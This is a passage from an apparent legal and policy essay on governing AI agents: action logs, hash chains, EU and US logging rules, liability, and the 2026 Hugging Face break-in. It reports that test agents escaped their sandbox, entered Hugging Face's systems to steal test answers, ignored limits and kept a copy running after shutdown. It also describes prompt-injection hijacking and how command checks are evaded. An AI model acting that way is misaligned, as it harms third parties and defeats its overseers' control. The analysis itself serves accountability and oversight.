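The counterparty sees the action where it takes effect, whatever model or host the agent uses. A supplier is well placed to enforce a limit of one account per customer, because it keeps the accounts and suffers the loss. But it can't see what the agent read beforehand, and it has little reason to stop an agent from ordering too much. A counterparty may also refuse an agent for commercial reasons, as Amazon's dispute with Perplexity showed.

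*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) combines several of these viewpoints. Its design checks the authority the agent has received, the owner's rules, and the website's statement of what each action does, including whether anyone can reverse it. Each check returns a verdict of permit, review or deny, and the strictest verdict applies. Suppose the firm's agent may spend $2,000, the firm's rules require a review of any purchase that cannot be returned, and the varnish maker's statement marks custom colours as final sale. An order for custom varnish would go to the manager, although neither the spending limit nor the varnish maker's statement would have stopped it alone. Two of the authors work at eBay, which would have to write such statements for its own marketplace.

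If the strictest verdict always applies, the checkers' false alarms also add up. If the deployer, host and supplier each wrongly flagged a different 1 per cent of lawful actions at random, the 999 false alerts would become almost 3,000, and review would take about 150 hours a day. The extra checks would catch few additional violations if all three lacked the same fact. The law should therefore assign each rule to the party that holds the facts it depends on. The deployer would check rules about data and approvals, and the counterparty would check rules about accounts and entry. Hosts could be responsible for suspending agents that are attacking other systems, because they can do so without knowing what the furniture firm meant to buy.

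## Recording what agents have done

When a runtime check fails to stop a bad order, investigators depend on the action log, which records what the agent did, when, and under whose authority. Most software already keeps some kind of log. Oswal and Cadeddu consider these logs adequate for debugging but not for a dispute, because the company whose conduct is in question writes, stores and displays them.

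### What each entry should contain

Suppose the wholesaler sues for the price of the 1,000 boxes of screws, and the furniture firm replies that its agent had no authority to order them. The log entry for that order would need at least eight fields.

| Field | Entry for the screws | What an investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Instance 4471 | Which software to examine |
| Principal | The furniture firm | Who answers for the order |
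| Authority | Credential the manager signed on 2 March | Whether the firm allowed orders of this kind |
| Action | Order 1,000 boxes at $4 each | What the agent did |
| Target | The firm's account with the wholesaler | Whose records to compare |
| Time | 3 March, 14:02:07 | Whether the credential was still valid |
| Result | Accepted, with the wholesaler's order number | Whether the action took effect |
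| Rule version | Purchasing policy 12, limit of $5,000 per order | Whether the order was within the limit at the time |

The rule version matters because companies change their rules. If the manager cut the limit to $2,000 the next morning, an investigator who saw only the current policy would wrongly conclude that the agent had exceeded its limit. Oswal and Cadeddu avoid a similar problem by keeping every version of an action's definition and linking each record to the version that governed it.

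The logged result should come from the wholesaler's reply, since an agent can report an order that never went through. The log should also include refusals, because ten refused attempts to raise a spending cap are a warning even if no money moved. But agents often retry after a refusal, and an agent stuck in a loop could fill the log. For actions their system does not recognise, Oswal and Cadeddu update one row per type of action instead of adding a row for every attempt. This is enough to alert a manager, but it doesn't record each attempt separately. A drafter should require separate entries for refused payments and other acts that the rules cover.

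### How a chain of fingerprints exposes changes

The firm keeps its own log, so it could alter an entry before handing it over. A hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from data, can expose such a change. Each entry includes the hash of the one before it, which links the entries in a chain.

A toy version computes each fingerprint by multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the entry's price in dollars and keeping the last three digits. The first entry uses zero as the previous fingerprint.

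| Entry | Calculation | Fingerprint | Fingerprint if someone changes $400 to $40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Varnish, $80 | 0 × 7 + 80 = 80 | 080 | 080 |
| 2. Screws, $400 | 80 × 7 + 400 = 960 | 960 | 600 |
| 3. Packing material, $120 | 960 × 7 + 120 = 6,840 | 840 | 320 |

If someone changes only the price in entry 2, that entry's fingerprint becomes 600, but entry 3 still lists it as 960. To hide the change, the forger must also rewrite entry 3 and every later entry. The new chain is consistent, but its final fingerprint is 320, so anyone who saved the original, 840, can tell that someone has rewritten the log.

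The toy rule is too weak for real use because an entry changed from $400 to $1,400 also gives 960. A real log would apply a function such as SHA-256 to the whole entry. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different entries with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

Oswal and Cadeddu also sign each entry with a private key. They concede that an operator who controls both the database and the signing could rewrite the whole log and sign it again. An earlier copy held by someone else would reveal the rewrite but not prevent it. A law should therefore require deployers to send their log's latest fingerprint to an independent body at set intervals. A deployer that does this every midnight can secretly rewrite only the current day's entries.

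The chain also needs protection against missing entries, because deleting entry 3 leaves a shorter chain in which everything matches. Oswal and Cadeddu therefore want every exported log to include the period it covers and whether it is complete, and to count as incomplete if the software cannot determine this. They report that they got this wrong at first, and that one of their verification programs checked nothing for fifty days while its status showed as ready. Regulators could catch such failures by requiring deployers to regularly insert an altered entry into a copy of the log and confirm that the verifier finds it.

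Signing a record takes time, and each record has to wait for the one before it. An agent can act faster if the system queues records and signs them later, but someone could alter a record before it is signed. The law should limit how long a record can remain unsigned.

### One action in many forms

An intact log is of little use if an investigator cannot recognise the actions in it. A coding agent can publish code by typing "git push origin main" at a command line, which leaves a line of text, by clicking a release button in a browser, which may leave only a record of a click, or by calling a software tool, which leaves the tool's name and inputs. An agent can also wrap the command in another one, as in "bash -c 'git push origin main'", and a program that checks only the first word will find "bash". A program that looks for destructive commands anywhere in the text can wrongly flag a search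 for the phrase "kubectl delete namespace prod", even though the search only reads files.

Wang (2026), in *CAVA*, proposes a common form for such events. CAVA stands for Canonical Action Verification and Attestation. It translates each event into nine fields: the version of the format, the kind of software the agent acted through, the tool, the operation, the risk category, the systems affected, whether the action is reversible, the target, and some limited technical details. A program then computes a fingerprint:

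F(a) = H(canon(C(a)))

Here, a is the original event and C(a) is its nine-field description. The function canon writes selected fields in a fixed order, and H is a hash function. Approvals attach to the fingerprint instead of the original text. If a manager approves publishing to one branch of the code and the agent publishes to another, the fingerprints differ and the approval does not apply.

The hash must leave out the kind of software and the tool if the typed command and the click are to share a fingerprint. For a payment, it must include the amount, which has no field of its own among the nine. Otherwise, approval of a $400 order would also cover one for $4,000. The nine fields describe only the action, so Wang's wider design attaches the agent's identity, the policy version and a time limit to the approval, and adds the result afterwards.

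Wang tested CAVA on 384 variants of 96 scenarios, and it scored 100 per cent on all nine measures. A simple system that matched the original text scored zero on seven of them. These results are weak evidence that CAVA would work elsewhere, as Wang largely accepts. Wang wrote the scenarios, and one measure used only six cases. The simple system also had no signed or hashed receipts, so it was bound to score zero on reproducing them.

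Some actions are hard to translate. A private script called "release-prod.sh" could do many different things, so CAVA can only mark it as uncertain or send it for review. A wrong translation produces a false record that looks orderly, so the law should require deployers to keep the original event alongside the translated one. Wang's company publishes the format but sells the translators it uses in production as part of a private product. Wang warns that a vendor's translator could become the only authority on what happened. A regulator that adopts a common format should therefore insist on access to the translators.

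### Logging duties in the EU and American proposals

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems, and that requirement does not apply yet. It would cover an agent that screens job applicants but not the furniture firm's purchasing agent.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be designed so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people to identify risks and substantial changes, and to monitor the system in use. These requirements apply to the provider, the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts its own name on it.

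Providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to activemind.legal's *Article 19*. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change either period. An employer that uses a recruitment agent on a software company's servers would therefore keep only the logs it controls, and the software company would keep the rest.

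The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, postponed these three articles without changing their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's listed sensitive areas, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could start using a recruitment agent in November 2027 and avoid the logging duties until the agent's design changed significantly. Agents change often, so how long they stay exempt will depend on what counts as a significant change.

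The Act specifies the minimum contents of a log only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. These logs must record the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Otherwise, as aai-institute's *Record keeping* notes, the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. Nannini and colleagues list two draft technical standards on logging. However, the only harmonised standard published for the Act by October 2026 covers quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

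Six months is also short compared with the time available for enforcement. Under the amended Act, the Commission's AI Office has five years to fine the companies it supervises directly. It can order them to retain data, but this helps only if the order arrives before they delete the logs.

The main American proposals differ from the EU's Act in whom the records are for. Its logs are for providers, deployers and the authorities. Those under Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would be for the agent's user, and those under the Stop Rogue AI Act mainly for organisations with agents on their own networks. Warner's bill would therefore do most to help someone who suspects their shopping agent of acting against their interests. The Stop Rogue AI Act includes standards for tamper-proof logs, whereas Article 12 does not mention tampering. A supplier cheated through false accounts would probably need a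 court order to see the log under the EU's Act or either bill.

### What a log can and cannot prove

A good log can prove that an agent with the firm's credential ordered 1,000 boxes at 14:02, that the spending limit was then $5,000, and that nobody has since changed the entry. But it cannot prove that it includes everything the agent did, and a person who runs an open-weight model at home can switch logging off. Investigators should therefore compare the log with the counterparty's records, which exist regardless of what software the buyer uses.

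The log also does not show what caused the mistake. The model may have misread the manager's request. Someone may have altered the description of the wholesaler's ordering tool, which the model reads to learn how to place an order. Or the model may have chosen 100, and a compromised piece of software added a zero. The entry for the order could look the same in all three cases. Oswal and Cadeddu call this problem unsolved. An investigator would need a record of the model, instructions, tool descriptions and other software that made up the agent at the time. Oswal and Cadeddu's own control system does not yet collect this. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer may be the only one who knows exactly which version responded.

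Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and a log can store it. But this reasoning is generated text, and it may leave out what determined the choice. Suppose the purchasing agent writes that it picked a varnish for its fast delivery. An investigator could replay the recorded situation 100 times with a slower delivery date. If the agent still picks that varnish every time, delivery speed probably did not determine the choice. This test requires the same model and everything the agent had read, so a list of the agent's actions is far from enough.

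Stated reasons are still worth keeping, because some are informative. If the agent wrote that it would invent a company name to get the discount again, that would be strong evidence of how the false accounts came about. An innocent explanation would be much weaker evidence.

Records of human approval have a similar weakness. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough to comply with Article 12, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. An entry that reads "approved by manager" does not show whether the manager's screen displayed the quantity. The log could include a copy of the approval screen and the manager's response time, but that would mean monitoring the manager as well.

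Responsibility is even harder to trace in a group of agents. Suppose one of the firm's agents writes in a shared file that new customers get 20 per cent off. A second agent suggests registering again under another name, and a third reads the suggestion and opens new accounts. An investigator can connect these steps only if each log entry lists the files and messages the agent had read. Even then, the log would not prove that the third agent would have behaved differently without the suggestion.

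About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, so removing any one of them would probably have made no difference. Evidence of how they coordinated has to come from the network or their unapproved message board rather than from the agents' own reports. Even if a log cannot be used to divide the blame among the agents, it may still show that they all belonged to one operator.

### The surveillance objection

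Detailed action logs create the surveillance that Mowshowitz feared, because the more a log contains, the more it reveals about the agent's user. If an agent handles someone's messages, shopping and appointments, one week of its log might include a search for a divorce lawyer, the purchase of a pregnancy test and a booking at a cancer clinic. The targets and times of actions reveal a great deal even if the log leaves out the messages. At 2,000 actions a day, six months of logs would contain about 365,000 entries about one person.

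One answer is to leave the log with the deployer and open it only after an incident. Because the fingerprints are chained, the furniture firm could send one a day to an independent body and keep the entries private. If a court later ordered the firm to disclose the entries, the body could confirm they were the originals. Very short entries need extra protection. If an entry contained only the name of one of 5,000 clinics, an outsider could compute all 5,000 fingerprints and find the match. Adding a long random number to each entry before computing its fingerprint prevents this.

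But a deployer under investigation could destroy the log. A fingerprint would show that the entries had existed but could not restore them. A software company that runs agents for the public would also hold the logs of millions of people, which would attract hackers and government demands. A closed log helps only if somebody notices the incident, and the supplier may never realise that five of its customers are the same firm.

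Deleting records early limits how much anyone can steal or demand, but it also destroys evidence of harm that takes time to surface. If each link in the chain of entries uses a fingerprint of an entry's contents, the firm can delete the contents, keep the fingerprint and still verify the remaining entries.

With sampling, the deployer records only a random fraction of actions in full. If the fraction is p, the chance of recording at least one of n harmful actions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A 1 per cent sample has a 1 per cent chance of including a single bad payment and about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of 300 bad payments. Sampling can therefore help a regulator estimate how often agents break a rule, but it is nearly useless in a dispute over one order.

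The table compares these approaches in two cases. In one, a supplier discovers five false accounts after eight months. In the other, the firm notices a mistaken payment the next day.

| Approach | Evidence of the false accounts | Evidence of the payment | What the log exposes about the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full log for two years, open to the authorities | Complete | Complete | Two years of activity |
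| Full log for two years, closed until an incident | Complete, unless the deployer has destroyed it | Same | Two years of activity, but only after an incident or a leak |
| Full log for 30 days | None | Complete | One month of activity |
| 1 per cent sample for two years | 5 per cent chance of at least one account opening | 1 per cent chance | About 14,600 actions |
| Two years for payments, contracts, new accounts and logins; seven days for the rest | Complete record of the account openings | Complete | Purchases and accounts, but only a week of reading and searching |

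The last approach is the best default, especially if the deployer opens the log only after an incident. It keeps records of the actions most likely to harm someone else and soon deletes most of the user's private browsing history. But the list of payments and accounts would still include the cancer clinic, so access should require a court order or a similarly independent decision.

Deployers can also leave out details. When an agent tries an action that Oswal and Cadeddu's system does not recognise, the system stores the names of the inputs but not their values. For an email, it would record that there was a recipient, a subject and a message, but not who received it or what it said. This is a sensible precaution for unfamiliar data, but the record would not show an investigator who received the furniture firm's customer list.

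Deleting records of what an agent read and searched for after a week can also make a hijacking harder to trace, because hijackings often start with something the agent read. If a product page contained hidden instructions to order 500 tins of varnish, the firm would still have a record of the order after a week but might have lost the page that caused it. The law should therefore require the deployer to stop deleting related entries as soon as a check flags an action or someone complains. Deployers could also keep a copy of whatever the agent read just before any large payment, for as long as they keep the payment record.

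## Holding someone liable when an agent breaks a rule

A log can show which agent broke a rule and which company was running it. A court or regulator must then decide whether the company has to pay damages or be punished for an act that none of its staff chose. The main test of the law on this point is the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

### An attack that nobody ordered

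On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had attacked its systems. The company had told law enforcement but did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible. It had been testing how well they could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment that should have had no internet access. The agents got out and entered Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to the test (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*), apparently without any human telling them to.

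According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the intrusion lasted about two and a half days, and Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. Stan's *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic's models had also escaped during testing and breached other organisations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes the July break-in as the most severe such activity the company has identified from its models.

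Hugging Face showed little interest in suing. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. He asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing resources to build cyber defences, and for the details of the attack so that others could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. A victim that was less forgiving, or had less standing in the industry, would need a legal claim.

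### Intent in computer-misuse law

To violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the American law that Amazon used against Perplexity, a person must "intentionally access" a computer. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told a Senate hearing that this requirement leaves neither civil nor criminal hacking law well equipped to deal with agents, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*.

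In *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, Laurie Voss (2026), a software developer who stresses that he is not a lawyer, looks for a possible defendant. He notes that even the versions of the offence aimed at carelessness require intentional access before the reckless or accidental damage. So nobody can commit the offence through carelessness alone.

The model is a poor defendant because it is not a legal person. The Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's assistant as a tool, and by that reasoning, whoever ran OpenAI's test used a tool to enter Hugging Face's systems, though they did not mean to enter them.

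OpenAI would also be hard to hold liable, because nobody there told the agents to go near Hugging Face. A person who orders a dog to attack someone is guilty because that person intended the attack, but OpenAI had no such intent. A company is also usually liable for what its employees do at work, but Voss reports that Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks this rule cannot apply because models are not employees. If it could, OpenAI might well lose. In Weil's analogy, a nightclub is liable for a bouncer who is too rough at the door but not for one who leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. OpenAI's agents resemble the rough bouncer, because they pursued the goal OpenAI had set by means it had forbidden.

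The closest precedents did not settle who is liable when an agent breaks a rule. In 2015 police seized a bot that a Swiss art collective had given $100 in bitcoin a week to buy random goods on illegal online markets. The bot had bought ten ecstasy pills. The police kept it for three months and charged nobody. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, the car's safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, although it had disabled the car's factory emergency braking. If prosecutors treated agents the same way, they might charge the employee who clicked "approve" and not the company that designed the approval screen.

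It would be better to keep the intent requirement for serious crimes and close the gap with civil liability and fines than to make careless hacking a crime. Voss points out that prosecutors have already used the CFAA against journalists and academics on weak legal theories. A lower standard would also expose the furniture firm's manager to prosecution for an agent's mistake. The Hawley–Murphy bill on hacking by agents, now called the AI Agent Accountability Act, would add criminal liability as well.

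### Objective standards for the people behind the agent

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin compare AI programs to agents that act for people and create risks of harm but lack intentions. They therefore propose that the law stop looking for the software's intentions and instead hold the people and companies that design, deploy and use it to objective standards, which do not depend on what anyone was thinking.

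When an agent breaks a rule, the law could hold someone liable either by presuming that people intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what they do, or by imposing a standard of conduct, such as reasonable care or strict liability. The presumption is useful in civil cases but faces a constitutional obstacle in American criminal trials. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a judge may not instruct jurors that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their acts.

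Ayres and Balkin argue that little is lost if the law stops requiring proof of intent for AI agents. In American libel law, for example, a public figure must prove "actual malice" so that people can discuss public affairs without fear of being held liable for an honest mistake, but software has no such freedom to protect. The argument is convincing for the software itself, but liability may still discourage the person who has to pay from a useful activity, so the choice of standard matters.

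**Negligence** makes a company pay if it failed to take reasonable care. Voss sets out the evidence on both sides of the Hugging Face case. In May, researchers from several institutions, including OpenAI, published a paper on the same test. They reported that agents looked for weaknesses beyond those they were assigned, and that OpenAI's normal safety filters blocked every attempted attack. OpenAI ran the July test with those filters off. People defending OpenAI have compared the test to a crash test, for which engineers may properly remove a car's brakes, though engineers do this on a closed track. A court should therefore focus more on how well OpenAI isolated and monitored its agents than on the disabled filters.

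In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) doubt that fault will remain a workable basis for responsibility. Liability for a human agent or a faulty machine depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions someone took, and the actions of autonomous software are harder to foresee and control. This concern is real, but courts generally ask whether the type of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. Each published incident makes negligence easier to prove in later cases. After July 2026, for example, no developer can plausibly call an agent's escape from a cyberattack test unforeseeable.

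**Strict liability** makes a company pay for harm it causes, even if it was careful. American law applies it to activities that stay dangerous even when people do them well, such as blasting, crop dusting and keeping wild animals. Weil would add developing frontier AI to the list. He would also require developers to carry **compulsory insurance** once they start using a model internally, before any product launch.

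An invented example shows how the rules differ. Suppose a test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $50 million of damage to outsiders, an average of $50,000 per test. Better isolation would cost $30,000 and cut the chance to 1 in 10,000 and the average damage to $5,000. A court would call it careless not to spend $30,000 to prevent $45,000 of expected damage.

| Rule | Does the company pay for isolation? | Who bears a $50 million loss if it happens |
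|---|---|---|
| Negligence, large company | Yes, to avoid liability | The victim, because the company took care |
| Strict liability, large company | Yes | The company |
| Strict liability, company worth $5 million | No | The company up to $5 million, the victim the rest |
| Compulsory insurance, insurer inspects the isolation | Yes, for a lower premium | The insurer |
| Compulsory insurance, insurer cannot judge the isolation | No | The insurer |

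The small company skips the isolation because it cannot lose more than it owns. Isolation would reduce its own expected loss from $5,000 to $500, so spending $30,000 on it is a bad investment for the company. Negligence law has the same weakness. Insurance corrects it only if insurers can tell a well-isolated test from a badly isolated one, and they have few past claims to learn from. One faulty model could also cause claims against thousands of policyholders at once.

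Strict liability affects how many tests a company runs as well as how carefully it runs them. A large company would run a test worth $33,000 to it under negligence, where it pays only for isolation. It would not run the same test under strict liability, because it would also have to count the remaining $5,000 of expected damage. That is the right result if only the company benefits from the test. But a test that reveals a dangerous ability also protects the public, and strict liability could discourage such a test unless the company also expects to pay for harm from untested models.

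Action rules can specify which acts trigger liability. Strict liability suits acts that are easy to identify and that an agent has no good reason to commit, such as entering a stranger's computer system without permission. Negligence is a better fit for judgments that even a careful agent might get wrong. An action rule can also simplify a negligence case, because in many American states an unexcused breach of a safety statute counts as negligence if the statute is meant to prevent that kind of harm. A supplier could then establish negligence by showing that the furniture firm's agent had opened a second account, without proving what a reasonable firm should have foreseen.

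Ayres and Balkin suggest a safe harbour for copyright that would give an AI company a defence if it had made sufficient efforts to reduce the risk of infringement. A legislature might offer a similar defence to deployers that use spending caps, runtime checks and logs. But installing these controls should not be enough, because Knight Capital's controls failed after its compliance department had approved them. A deployer should also have to show that it tested the controls and acted on their warnings.

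### Company decisions behind "rogue" agents

OpenAI received several warnings before the break-in. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs 64 days of decisions from the company's own disclosures.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI observed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent posting on a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Did not shut anything down |
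| 27 June | A monitoring alert about activity in the research environment | Staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | An alert that revealed a serious compromise of an internal system | Made partial fixes, then resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 10–13 July | Nothing recorded until a further alert on 19 July | The agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Confirmation that its models were involved | Told the public on 21 July and shut down the research models on 23 July |
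| 29 July | A last copy of a model still running | Found it six days after the shutdown |

Nguyen and colleagues argue that words such as "rogue" and "misaligned" present the incident as something the machine did. People at OpenAI set the goals and the safeguards, and decided to continue after each alert. An investigator who starts by asking why the model misbehaved may help the company defend itself, because the answer will be complicated and novel. Nguyen and colleagues would treat the incident as a conventional failure of operational and technical safeguards, for which the law already holds companies accountable.

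Their argument fits this case well. People decided to resume testing on 7 July, three days before the break-in began, and a court can judge that decision without any theory of machine intent. But the public evidence is still limited. Nearly all of it comes from OpenAI, Hugging Face and a report by two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. The report did not assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards were.

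The argument is less helpful where a company had no warning. If the furniture firm bought a reputable purchasing agent and set sensible limits, an investigator might find nothing wrong with the manager's decisions, and the cheated supplier would then get nothing under a negligence rule. Nguyen and colleagues also go too far in describing outputs as "simply" the result of human decisions. Investigators also need to know how the models behaved, at least to work out which precautions would have prevented the harm.

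### Several companies behind one agent

OpenAI trained the models, deployed the agents and was the party they worked for, but most agents involve more companies. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft helped to fund, point out that a developer knows its model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it. The companies that adapt the model know more about its purpose but often have less technical skill. The final user understands the task best but may never hear about faults that these companies already know about. Some faults appear only when two companies' software interacts, so neither company could have found them alone.

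Reed and colleagues would keep the user primarily responsible and give the other companies duties that match their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. This is a fair way to divide the loss among the companies, but a victim's claim should not start there, because victims cannot see what each company did. A cheated supplier should be able to recover its whole loss from the furniture firm, whose name is on the agent's credential. The firm could then claim a share from the developer or software company if their product was at fault. The law would have to limit contract terms that exclude such claims, because otherwise the smallest company in the chain would always pay.

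Even so, a developer could escape liability if each firm's loss is small. Suppose a model update causes the purchasing agents of 10,000 firms to invent company names, and each firm has to repay $600. The total is $6 million, but no single firm would sue over $600, so a regulator would have to bring the case or the firms would have to sue as a group. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) likewise sees the essential gaps in liability especially with model developers.

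### Regulators who rely on existing law

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) is made up of four British regulators, which cover competition, finance, data protection and communications. On 30 October the regulators published a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), that sets out how existing legal and regulatory frameworks apply to personal AI agents. In a letter to ministers on 16 November, they explained what they expect of firms that bring such agents to market (DRCF, 2026).

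The DRCF was blunter in an earlier paper. According to Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*, the DRCF warned that no UK regulator would accept "my agent did it" as a defence, since an organisation's responsibility for complying with the law does not decrease as its agents become more autonomous. But it also described a "many hands problem", in which several companies contribute to one harmful outcome. The law firm Wiggin quotes the DRCF as saying that greater autonomy and cascading errors "may make it harder to establish responsibility". A regulator can therefore insist that somebody is always responsible and still struggle to prove who it is.

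Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), made a similar argument at a Reuters event on 25 September. According to Zweifel-Keegan, he said it was not yet time for new laws because nobody had shown that product liability and consumer protection law were insufficient. He accused companies of describing agents as if they were people to avoid liability. He argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool.

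That comparison settles the easy case, in which a person asks for the harmful act, but nobody asked for it at Hugging Face. Ferguson's better point was that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan reads this as a de facto federal standard for record-keeping, though the FTC has not adopted it as a rule.

Ferguson had previously been wary of acting against AI companies. As a commissioner in 2024, he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake reviews, because the FTC's power over unfair practices requires proof of substantial injury that people could not avoid. The FTC later cancelled its order against Rytr under his leadership. His position is consistent, because an actual break-in provides the evidence of harm he found missing in Rytr's case. But it means the FTC would usually act after the damage, whereas a rule on agents' actions can apply before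 it.

### Investigations and lawsuits

The FTC has opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, reportedly covering the companies' controls on agents, their handling of consumer data and the incidents in which agents left their test environments. Nguyen and colleagues also list inquiries by a Senate subcommittee and by state attorneys general, some acting jointly and others, such as those of Alabama, Montana and Florida, on their own.

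California has gone furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November. His office's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

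The complaint avoids the problem of intent by relying on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights a community shares. Bonta can try to prove both claims through OpenAI's decisions and statements, without showing that anyone at the company wanted to enter Hugging Face. For instance, the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

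The nuisance claim looks harder to win. The agents entered one company's systems, so Bonta has to connect a private loss to a right the public shares. He argues that OpenAI's practices could put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A court would have to decide how likely that danger must be before it counts as a nuisance. OpenAI told Boone that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened.

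The penalties depend on how the court counts violations. California is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If each of 80 incidents counted once against both, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. If the court instead counted each user OpenAI misled, the total for one million users would be $5 billion. California also asks for restitution, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and a court order to change OpenAI's practices. The order may matter most, because it could require specific safeguards before the next test.

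On 1 June, before the break-in, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT. The state's claims include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance (PPC Land, 2026). The case concerns a chatbot, but a ruling on whether strict liability applies to AI would also matter for agents.

The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers tests like OpenAI's. If they are right, the Act would not apply even when such a test harmed an outsider. Victims in Europe also cannot rely on the proposed AI Liability Directive, which the EU has withdrawn, as AIhub notes.

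### Incidents that nobody has to report

OpenAI may have had no duty to disclose the break-in under state AI law. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" and define the term identically. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The break-in met none of these thresholds.

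The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Three conditions must all hold:

- **The model used deceptive techniques against its developer.** The agents bypassed restrictions and tried to complete the test with stolen answers. But they may simply have used every available means, and in July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide this.
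- **The deception happened outside a test designed to elicit it.** OpenAI's test was about cyberattacks, but apparently not about attacking a real company, so this condition is arguably met.
- **The incident showed "materially increased catastrophic risk".** This is the hardest condition to satisfy, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

A company would therefore need to investigate an incident thoroughly to find out whether the law required a report. Arnold and Llerena object that reports are supposed to produce that information in the first place. Even when a company must report, the laws require little more than a date and a short summary.

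They would extend reporting to incidents that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology and cyberattacks, or show that security failed. They would also cover models that developers use internally before release. A company could send a brief notice at once and a full report after dealing with the emergency. Legislators should let an agency refine the list of reportable incidents and give it the power to investigate.

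The word "unexpected" would still leave room for argument, because a developer can say that it expects its models to misbehave in tests. The law could set a clearer rule based on actions, requiring a report whenever an agent enters an outside computer system without permission, gets past the limits of its test environment, or disables the software monitoring it. A developer can usually establish these facts within hours, without deciding whether the model was deceptive. Such a rule would have applied to OpenAI before the break-in, because the agents had gained forbidden internet access by 26 May.

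Lowering the threshold would produce many more reports. If OpenAI's 80 incidents are typical of a large developer, an agency could easily handle them, but a similar duty on every deployer of a purchasing agent might bring in thousands of reports a day about mistyped passwords. Deployers should only have to report entries that succeeded or caused a loss. Companies that report promptly should also face lower penalties, since a company that expects a lawsuit has a reason not to look closely for incidents. If California proves that OpenAI made 27 public disclosures but acknowledged more than 80 incidents to investigators, the difference would suggest how much a voluntary system can miss.

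### Agents without an owner

California could sue because it knew the agents belonged to OpenAI. In *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, Lopez (2026) accepts that companies can be held liable for agents they own but asks what happens when an agent has no owner. In Lopez's hypothetical, an agent called Lucy starts in a laboratory or on a teenager's laptop, creates a digital wallet that only it controls, and copies itself to a rented server. Nobody has yet documented an agent like this, though Lopez sees no technical obstacle to one.

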